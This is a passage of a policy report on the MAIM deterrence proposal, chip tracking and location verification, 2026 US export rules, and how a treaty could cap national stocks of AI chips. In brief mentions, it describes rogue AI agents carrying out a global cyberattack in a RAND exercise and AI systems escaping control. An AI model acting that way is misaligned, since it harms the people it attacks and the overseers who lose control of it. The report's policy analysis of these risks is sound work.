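Delaney thinks an attack on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Iran's strikes on data centres fit this pattern, since Iran launched them after a major American and Israeli assault. They show that a state already at war will attack data centres, but not that a state would start a war by doing so.

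### Who gets the blame

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution (identifying the attacker). This is a good defence of the threat's power to deter, but it doesn't cover how the victim responds to an attack, which may depend heavily on whom it blames.

RAND explored a related problem in an exercise where participants played the American president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* reports that correctly identifying the source of the attack was key to shaping the international response. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could make this harder by imitating another country's coding style and methods.

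MAIM could make a false accusation more likely, because a state that announces its red lines may be held responsible for attacks it didn't carry out. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete. Suppose China had publicly threatened to disable any American project that crossed a certain line, and Russia then secretly disabled one. The United States would already have a reason to suspect China.

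Delaney has tried to estimate how a confrontation would turn out if China threatened an American project. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI development by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work roughly as its proponents predict.

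The same figures imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks successfully and the United States refuses to back down. Some of those cases would presumably lead to war. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and the last two concern decisions no government has faced, but they show why someone can find MAIM's logic plausible and still fear it.

### Would leaders hold back?

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, uses game theory to model the United States and China as they pursue AGI. It starts with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated.

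In an invented example, each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither sabotages the other. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. If both do, each gets 1. Each state does better by sabotaging, whether it expects its rival to hold back (4 instead of 3) or to sabotage too (1 instead of 0). Both therefore sabotage and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Root finds that mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but that the dominant outcome when the game is played once is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, which is surprising because repetition usually helps players escape a prisoner's dilemma by letting each reward the other for cooperating. The outlook improves when the model includes growing dangers to both sides, such as misuse or loss of control,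 which could give them a reason to cooperate against the spread of dangerous AI.

This supports the claim that states would want to sabotage each other. But in Root's one-off game and in the exercises Abecassis describes, they carry out the sabotage. Under MAIM, nobody is supposed to attack because nobody makes a bid for dominance. A constant exchange of sabotage might slow the race, but it would also give each side repeated chances to misjudge how far it could go.

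Other games suggest that fear of losing would make governments more aggressive. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which teams play governments and technology companies. The game's developers found that when governments thought they were falling behind, they sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI.

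*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports something similar from a RAND game in which participants advised an imaginary American government. Those who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Carrying it out would have meant bypassing the normal government procedures through which officials might catch a mistake about what a foreign data centre was doing. Real leaders might be more careful than the players, because they would have to live with the results.

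### Dropping the threat

Mazarr thinks the threat of attack is itself the problem. If each side is ready to attack but can't tell when the danger has arrived, he expects both to watch each other with near-paranoia. He proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, based on his different forecast that superintelligence would arrive in many small steps over a long period, with AI becoming powerful in some fields well before others. Many of the benefits would take years to appear, because people would still have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. No single advance would let one state dominate the rest, so rivals would have little reason to attack.

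He worries more about a series of smaller emergencies, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system causing harm on its own. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little about most of these.

His strategy has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and they might cooperate against shared dangers such as biological terrorism. The United States would gather as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI and on signs of misuse or loss of control. It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make itself hard to hurt by dispersing, concealing, hardening and duplicating its AI infrastructure, and by preparing the rest of the country to keep working through disruptions.

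Mazarr thinks that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. In his view, nuclear deterrence worked because each side could still retaliate after being attacked, so neither could gain by attacking first. He wants AI infrastructure to be resilient for the same reason, which is close to the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave data centres vulnerable.

Two parts of his strategy conflict. If both countries hide and scatter their data centres, each will know less about what the other is doing, and he considers that knowledge essential. Hardening would also take years, and a rival that feared an American bid for dominance would have a reason to attack before the work was finished. It might not trust an American promise of restraint.

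Much depends on Mazarr's forecast. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is compatible with a long series of small steps, but even a steady acceleration can widen the gap between rivals. Mazarr recognises that a sharp threshold would change the situation, and that leaders might act on a mistaken belief in one. He says that so far neither country seems to expect such a moment, and that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual. That makes an attack less likely for now, but it also means the threat of sabotage is doing little to restrain anyone.

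Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), focuses on surviving the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes. The United States would make its AI infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disaster and keep as many choices open as possible. They say explicitly that Rideout is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

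If other countries were resilient enough to withstand whatever a successful project produced, the gain from winning would be smaller. Suppose it fell from 100 to 20, with L still at 20 and S at zero. Sabotage would then have to succeed only a little over half the time to deter the project, and some states might decide the race wasn't worthwhile. But the same hardening would protect a state's own project, so sabotage would be less likely to succeed if that state raced anyway.

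Both RAND strategies deal better with the danger that a rival will use AI to dominate others than with the danger that it will lose control of a superintelligence. Mazarr's plans for resilience include research on alignment and control, and better defences might contain a weaker system that escaped. But neither strategy would stop another country from building a system that nobody could contain, so a government that took that danger seriously would still want a way to make its rival stop.

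## Why does the deterrence proposal track chips but set no limit on them?

Threats of sabotage may not deter terrorists, so *Superintelligence Strategy* adds a second set of measures to MAIM, called nonproliferation, to keep dangerous AI away from them and from small pariah states. The most detailed of these measures is compute security, a system for tracking the location of every high-end AI chip.

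Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to guard AI chips much as they guard enriched uranium. But they also want the United States to make more chips, and their measures for deterrence and compute security do not limit how many a great power may hold.

### How the tracking would work

A company that wanted to sell high-end chips would first apply for a licence, naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. In the United States, it would apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Companies with a good record might be exempt, as long as they reported every resale or move. The government would have a ledger of who held which chips.

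Owners could lie, so officers would visit data centres and compare the chips with the ledger. In the paper's example, a facility in Singapore buys chips under a valid licence and then secretly sends them to China. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still in place. Owners who cheated would face fines, criminal charges or a ban on buying more chips. Officials would also verify the disposal of chips declared broken or obsolete, because owners could otherwise write off working chips and secretly resell them.

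Some of the enforcement could be built into the chips' firmware, the code closest to the hardware. The firmware could report a chip's location and disable the chip if someone tampered with it or moved it across a border without authorisation. It could also require a new cryptographic signature at regular intervals, so that a stolen chip would stop working when its permission ran out. And it could block connections to chips outside an approved list, which would make it harder to build a large cluster from smuggled parts.

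The paper argues that a firmware update could add many of these functions to existing chips, because chips such as the H100 already have security features that engineers could adapt. The aim is to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not to achieve perfect security.

### What a signal's delay reveals

The coordinates a chip reports don't prove where it is, because its owner could fake the report. A better method uses a landmark, which is a trusted computer at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark times the reply.

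No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have spent more than 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is at most

300 × 5 = 1,500 km

from the landmark. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

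Suppose a customer in Malaysia buys chips, and the landmark is in Singapore. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 25 milliseconds to make the round trip. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shanghai. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is, because a busy network can delay the reply from a chip that hasn't moved. An owner can make a chip look farther from the landmark than it is, but not nearer.

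If several landmarks are used, the chip must be within range of all of them, which can narrow the area a good deal. According to the paper, the method should place a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to tell reliably whether a chip is in Singapore or in the Malaysian city across a strait about a kilometre wide.

The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted it could use a cheap computer near the landmark to respond in the chip's place. Even a genuine response shows only where the chip is, and the person using it may be in another country.

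### Whom the tracking is for

Hendrycks and his co-authors want to restrain superpowers by changing their intentions and rogue actors by limiting their capabilities. Tracking chips helps to limit rogue actors because a terrorist group can't make its own chips and has to get them from someone whose chips are tracked.

The other nonproliferation measures have the same targets. Companies would protect their model weights (the numbers inside a trained model) well enough to stop well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, though not a superpower's spies. States might agree to ban publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, because published weights can't be taken back. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and check the identity of researchers who needed help with sensitive biology. These measures matter because chip tracking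 might not stop a group that obtained the weights, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

The third part of the strategy, competitiveness, gives a reason not to limit chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a nation's power will depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has, since AI systems running on them could do the work of a skilled labour force. It recommends that the United States manufacture high-end chips at home, so that a crisis over Taiwan wouldn't cut off its supply. Hendrycks imagines rivalry in chip manufacturing during the standoff. A cap would restrict that rivalry, which is probably the simplest explanation for why the proposal doesn't include one.

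This creates some tension with MAIM, because a country with its own chip plants would be harder to cut off from supplies and could replace damaged chips sooner, although the plants would become targets too. A larger stock of chips would also let a state run more AI researchers at once if it started a recursion.

### Does MAIM give up on counting chips?

Besides deterrence by threat, the paper calls for governments to record, inspect and account for every high-end chip. It does not propose a negotiated ceiling on chips between the great powers. MAIM is closer to a limit on use, since it forbids a recursion but leaves each state free to own as many chips as it likes.

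A fairer criticism is that the United States and China could each track their chips as the deterrence paper proposes without showing each other their records. The paper asks the United States to track its own chips and encourage China to do the same, because neither country gains if terrorists get them. It compares this to American help in securing Russia's uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed.

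Compute security can succeed completely without doing anything about the rivalry that MAIM is supposed to manage. Suppose the United States tracks ten million chips perfectly, China tracks two million, and no terrorist obtains any. China still doesn't know whether the United States plans to have twenty million chips next year, and it has no agreement that would prevent this.

The paper's defenders reply that deterrence could lead states to be more open about their compute. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests states that value their mutual vulnerability might agree to disclose how much compute they have, where it is and how they use it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to make states more willing to accept inspections, and think location checks could eventually supplement spying and sabotage.

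This is plausible for the equipment. States must be able to count chips to enforce a cap on them, and treaty inspectors would need much the same ledgers, cameras and disposal checks. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM would work but still think many of the paper's nonproliferation measures are worth taking, so a government could adopt the tracking measures without accepting the case for sabotage.

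It is harder to see why a state would share its chip ledger with a rival that was threatening its data centres, since the ledger would show the rival where to strike. Under MAIM this exposure is partly intended, because each side is supposed to stay vulnerable, but a government that doubted its rival's restraint would have a good reason to keep the ledger secret.

### Tracking in late 2026

The United States has moved towards tracking chips, but mainly to keep them from Chinese companies. Its strictest controls also cover Russia, Iran and North Korea, so they overlap somewhat with the paper's concern about pariah states.

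The Chip Security Act would make location verification a legal requirement. The Senate version of May 2025 would give companies six months from enactment to add a location check to export-controlled chips, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. Exporters would have to tell BIS if anyone diverted or tampered with the chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the legislation, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, but it was still a bill at the start of December 2026. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that several lawmakers wanted to attach it and related bills to the annual defence bill.

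Nvidia has started to track some chips without waiting for the law to require it. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, which relies partly on communication delays, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

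Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, still far fewer than OpenAI alone can use. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out. It has some leverage because partners must join to keep their official status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

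Nvidia has rejected the other half of the paper's idea, a chip that someone can disable remotely. It argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The month before, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A remote off-switch in an American chip would be well suited to a maiming attack, so China would have a reason to refuse such chips even if Washington intended the switch only for use against terrorists.

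Location checks could show where chips go after a sale, which paper records can miss. In a recent case, Nvidia's advanced Blackwell hardware turned up in a Shanghai data centre, according to a Bloomberg report recounted in *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte, which supplied the servers, confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. A working location check should have revealed the move to Shanghai, which would not have appeared in Gigabyte's sales record. Malaysia now plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

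### When the chip stays put

A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet instead of smuggling one into China. The chip's location report will be accurate, because the chip never leaves Malaysia.

American rules have gradually caught up with this. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence to receive advanced chips wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). In November, BIS (2026) announced another rule to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries.

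The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how it works. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to

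12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

In about 15 days, 750 H100s running at half their rated speed could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the size that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work as a unit, so a Chinese company might stay below it by renting from several unconnected sites.

The rule also covers already installed chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says a foreign data centre must get permission if it later uses them to provide the restricted access, and BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how data centres check their customers. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, although buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the sale.

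This goes further than the ledger in *Superintelligence Strategy* because it covers a chip's users as well as its owner. But it may not survive in full. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, and had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it authority over remote access. Only the House has passed that bill.

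### A limit that only one side sets

The United States loosened its policy on selling some chips directly to China while it tightened control over rented chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review of licences for certain chips, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports that the change allows sales of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, in return for a 25% fee to the American government. The change excludes Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to Newsday.

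One condition of these sales looks a little like a cap. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received for use in the United States. If American customers had received a million H200s, customers in China and Macau could receive up to 500,000.

This limit is very different from a negotiated stock cap because Washington set it alone, it rises whenever Americans buy more of the chip, and it doesn't count the chips that China makes for itself. It has also had little chance to matter, since Chinese data centres have bought few of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from those sales was near zero.

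Congress is also considering a way to count China's chips without China's consent. The China AI Power Report Act would require an annual American assessment of China's AI chips, data centres and computing capacity, compared with those of the United States and its partners. A House committee approved its version 47–0 in January 2026, according to Siasat's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. The report could equally help a government choose targets for sabotage or help treaty inspectors check whether China had declared all its chips.

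The hope in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that China will copy the United States once it sees Americans guarding chips like uranium. But American policy is mainly meant to restrict Chinese companies, while American companies buy as many chips as they can, so China has little reason to see tracking as a shared defence against terrorists. China would have more to gain from disclosing its chip records if tracking came with limits on American chips as well.

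## How would a negotiated cap on chip stocks work?

Published proposals for AI treaties cover how to count chips in much more detail than how many each country may hold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues describes the counting most fully. It doesn't cap any country's total stock, but a treaty that did could use most of the same mechanisms.

### Deciding what to count

Negotiators would have to agree on which chips the cap covers, and no sharp line separates AI chips from other processors. The draft includes chips designed mainly for AI and any others that people can effectively repurpose for it. Today's AI chips are fairly easy to recognise, because they have a lot of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in AI. An H100 AI chip costs about $30,000 and is typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than an ordinary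 computer's processor, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence. A treaty could leave out laptops and games consoles, since nobody could train a leading model on a modest number of them.

A cap on the plain number of chips would reward a country for replacing slow chips with fast ones, so it makes more sense to limit capacity. Suppose a country has 450,000 H100s, 200,000 chips that are each 2.3 times as fast, and 300,000 older chips that are each 0.3 times as fast. Its stock is

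450,000 + (200,000 × 2.3) + (300,000 × 0.3) = 1,000,000 H100-equivalents,

although it has only 950,000 chips.

The choice of conversion can favour one side. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, while the draft's definition starts from 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit. A chip that matched the H100 at 16-bit, but was three times as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, would count as 1 H100-equivalent on the draft's scale and 1.5 on Epoch AI's. A country with many such chips would prefer the draft's scale because its stock would count as smaller.

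A country could also design chips with modest rated speeds but a lot of memory. The draft guards against this by requiring monitoring for any group of chips whose speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s.

The treaty would also need a rule for which country's total each chip counts toward. The draft makes each state responsible for the chips in its jurisdiction. Under a cap, an American company could then keep 500,000 chips off the American total by putting them in a country outside the treaty. Counting chips by owner would prevent this, but a Chinese company could then keep chips off the Chinese total by renting them from a foreign owner. The treaty could count a chip against both the country that hosts it and the country whose companies use it, though this would discourage a lot of harmless foreign investment.

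### Declaring the opening stock

Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in its territory, bring it into a declared facility and hand over a register. The register would list the chips' locations, types and numbers, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. States would update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Smaller groups of chips might have to move to a bigger site, and their owners would use them remotely.

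Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version. States would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors could start with the most important sites, but states would have more time to hide the others.

A false opening declaration is especially dangerous, because later records won't reveal it. If a country has 1,100,000 chips and declares 1,000,000, its accounts can balance every year while 100,000 chips stay hidden. Under the draft, officials would therefore check declarations against sales records, interview people who know how to build data centres, and send inspectors to accompany the local authorities. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would make their own checks. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each government would assume the other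 was hiding chips.

Inspectors would also need to reach the sites quickly. The draft suggests that every site be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights, and it would let the inspecting body tell a state to move its chips to fewer sites.

### Following new chips from the factory

Once inspectors have a baseline, they need to count the chips added to it. Under the draft, they would monitor the manufacture of processors and high-bandwidth memory, then follow the chips through testing, packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

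Under a cap, inspectors would also check the number of chips against a limit. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting chip plants to confirm, for example, that they make no more than a maximum number of chips or produce only authorised designs. If a treaty closed a plant, satellite images and electricity use could show whether it stayed closed.

Inspectors can also check counts from one stage of production against counts from another. Suppose each chip needs five stacks of memory. Memory makers ship 5 million stacks to packaging plants, which report 900,000 finished chips. Those chips would use 4.5 million stacks, so the plants have to account for the other 500,000, which would be enough for 100,000 more chips. Some stacks may have failed testing or still be in storage, and inspectors could ask to see them.

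A secret chip plant would need equipment that is hard to buy unnoticed. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, points out that $400 million transactions are much easier to trace than $40,000 ones. One chipmaking machine costs the larger amount, while a chip costs closer to the smaller.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could monitor certain former missile plants for 13 years, and weigh or sometimes x-ray large vehicles as they left. Checking what leaves a factory works less well for chips, because they are much smaller than missiles and their capabilities can't be seen from the outside.

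Much of this work would have to happen in Taiwan, whose government China does not recognise. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement already used for nuclear inspections there. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Keeping the ledger

With a baseline and a record of new chips, inspectors can work out how many chips a country ought to have:

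expected stock = opening stock + chips received − chips transferred out − verified retirements.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all the chips are H100s. A country starts the year with 1,000,000, receives 300,000, transfers none abroad and retires 50,000 under supervision. Its expected stock is

1,000,000 + 300,000 − 0 − 50,000 = 1,250,000.

Inspectors visit the declared sites and count 1,235,000 chips, which is 15,000, or 1.2%, fewer than expected. The country may have hidden the missing chips, or a clerk may have entered one shipment twice. The seriousness of the gap depends on what AI models could be trained with 15,000 chips.

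If the country's cap were 1,300,000, it would be under the cap on either count. Inspectors would have no grounds for complaint if the treaty set only a cap, so the treaty would also need a rule for chips that nobody can account for. The simplest rule is to keep counting them against the cap until someone finds them or proves they no longer exist. Otherwise, a country at its cap could lose 15,000 chips a year and buy 15,000 replacements. After ten years, it might have 150,000 hidden chips and still officially be within its cap.

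Under the draft's rules, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors have overseen their destruction and certified it, so the country couldn't account for the missing chips by saying that they burned out and went to the dump. Nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission.

Serial numbers matter because a count alone can miss a swap. If the country filled the gap with 15,000 smuggled chips, inspectors would still count the expected 1,250,000. Comparing serial numbers would show that 15,000 registered chips were gone and 15,000 unregistered ones had appeared. It would also help stop a country from moving chips between two sites so that inspectors count them twice. The draft makes such double counting harder by requiring 14 days' notice and approval before a state transfers any AI chips, and by letting inspectors watch the transfer.

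Inspectors can also check the countries' ledgers against each other. A chip that leaves one account should soon appear in another, and the number of chips that factories ship should match the number that countries receive. If factories shipped 1,000,000 chips in a year and the national ledgers recorded 990,000 arrivals, inspectors would know that 10,000 had disappeared on the way, even if every data centre's records were perfect.

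### Choosing the cap

Past arms control treaties offer several models for setting the limit. START I, signed in 1991, gave the United States and the Soviet Union the same ceiling of 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by tonnage and allowed the United States and Britain five tons of battleships for every three of Japan's. It also named the ships each navy would scrap. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of strategic missile launchers.

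The effects of each model depend heavily on how much computing capacity each country starts with. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts America's capacity at roughly ten times China's. The table assumes that the United States starts with 10 million H100-equivalents and China with 1 million, and shows the most that each could have after five years under some hypothetical caps.

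| Type of cap | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ceilings of 4 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Two-to-one ratio, with ceilings of 6 and 3 million | 6 million | 3 million |
| Freeze | 10 million | 1 million |
| Growth of up to 20% a year | 24.9 million | 2.5 million |
| Additions of up to 500,000 a year | 12.5 million | 3.5 million |

Equal ceilings would affect the two countries unequally. In this example, the United States would have to scrap 6 million H100-equivalents, while China could quadruple its stock. China might also struggle to reach the ceiling. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that Huawei would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even if it made two million AI chips. Unless foreign companies sold China more chips, an equal ceiling could constrain only the United States for years.

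A freeze avoids arguments about the right number, because each side keeps the chips it has. It also preserves the American lead. If governments announced a freeze in advance, companies would have a strong reason to buy as many chips as possible before it began. Negotiators could reduce the rush by setting each state's limit at the stock it held on an earlier date and requiring states to retire any chips they had added since.

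The two growth limits in the table affect the American lead very differently. If both countries' stocks grow by 20% a year, the ratio stays at ten to one, but the gap widens from 9 million chips to about 22 million. If each country may add the same number of chips, the gap stays at 9 million and the ratio falls to less than four to one. It is unclear whether the ratio or the gap matters more. A state worried about being left behind might care about the ratio, while one worried about what a rival could build might care more about the rival's total.

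Negotiators could also cap production instead of stocks. If factories make P H100-equivalents a year and each chip lasts L years, the world's stock eventually settles at about

P × L.

If plants made 2 million chips a year and each chip lasted five years, the stock would be 10 million. A production cap would be easier to enforce, since inspectors would have only a few plants to watch. But it wouldn't settle how countries divided the chips or fix the total precisely. If owners kept their chips for eight years, the stock would reach 16 million.

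### What the draft treaty limits

The draft by Scher and colleagues mainly controls where chips are and what people do with them. It would allow a state to hold ten million H100-equivalents, as long as they were in declared facilities and inspectors could confirm that nobody was using them for forbidden work.

The treaty's closest provision to a cap on chip stocks is a clause that lets its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would allow enough production to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, while preventing a stockpile that would help a state race ahead after leaving the treaty. The clause doesn't specify a number. The council acts only by consensus, so either country could block a limit.

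The draft is much more definite about training. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and forbids anyone to use more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a model that predates the treaty. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 threshold by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them for public download, so a treaty couldn't recall them, but it could try to stop people from making them much more capable.

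A developer planning a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would submit its code and data to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also allow larger runs for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, the same body would approve any sale or transfer of advanced AI chips.

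If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off, and the inspectors would check that they stayed off. This rule comes closer to a stock cap than the production clause does, because a country that wanted to use more chips would have to open more of them to inspection. But the limit would depend on the inspectors' abilities and would rise as their methods improved.

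### Other proposals with "caps"

Few proposals would cap a country's stock of chips. Several use "cap" to mean something else. For example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap (2023)* is a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, and its cap limits the computing used for an AI system, not the chips a country owns.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a cap on chip stocks. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would make very large training runs impossible or very difficult. The controls include a worldwide registry and limits on how many chips companies may produce or sell. But the number that Koopmanschap and Barten list for the proposal is a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP on a training run, which doesn't determine how many chips to allow.

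Other plans limit computing speed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and others, would prohibit anything above 10^19 FLOP/s, and that Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would set the limit at 10^20. An H100's 16-bit speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s, so these limits equal roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Because the limits apply to particular activities, a country could comply and still own millions of chips.

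*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. The United States and its allies would give each advanced chip a unique identity and track it from fabrication to destruction, which would provide much of the information needed for a ledger. Members could own any number of chips but would agree not to use them for excessively risky training. Countries outside the agreement would have restricted access to the most advanced chips.

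The most ambitious recent plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan, explains that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones to sites that both could audit. The planners estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments would also limit how capable AI could become and raise that limit together. The number of chips would keep growing, and citizens might receive a dividend tied to compute production.

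Plan A includes a possible limit on consumer chips, meant to stop any one country from gathering enough of them for a secret project. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of these chips were on course to roughly double, governments might have to introduce cap-and-trade, redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them, or both. Under cap-and-trade, governments issue a fixed number of permits, which companies can buy and sell.

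The clearest figure comes from a unilateral American proposal. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reports that American officials considered letting each Chinese company buy at most 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, with similar AMD chips counting towards the total. Twenty companies could still have bought 1.5 million chips, and the limit would not have covered chips made in China. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed adjusting the permitted performance of chips that American companies sell to China, based on a yearly intelligence assessment of what China can make. That proposal would account for China's overall capacity but leave the American stock unrestricted.

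| Proposal | Main number | Maximum stock for each country? |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP per training run | No, only optional limits on yearly production |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP per training run | No, but includes production limits |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP per training run, 10^19 FLOP/s | No |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP per training run, 10^20 FLOP/s | No |
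| Plan A | 98.5% of existing chips located | No, but a possible limit on consumer chips |
| American sales cap | 75,000 H200s per Chinese company | No |

This gap may exist partly because limits on training address the danger more directly. A stock cap meant to stop dangerous training would still need inspectors to find out what people were doing with the chips.

### What a cap offers that MAIM lacks

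Under MAIM, rivals would have to judge whether AI systems were running a company's research, which Anthropic itself finds hard to measure. A cap would give them physical objects to count. If American and Chinese inspectors disagreed about how many chips were in a building, they could count again, without having to agree on what superintelligence is or when it will arrive.

A cap can also set a limit that a developer would break well before its AI became dangerous. *AI Breakout Time* argues that the more chips a developer has, the faster it can move from one level of capability to the next. Suppose a forbidden project would take six months with 10 million chips, and its speed is proportional to the number of chips. With 1 million chips, it would take five years, which would give other countries much longer to notice and respond. Better algorithms would shorten that time, and a smaller stock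 would slow a project much less if the project needed only a small part of the stock to begin with.

A ceiling below present stocks would give more warning than one far above them, but it would cost more from the first day.

### What a cap would cost

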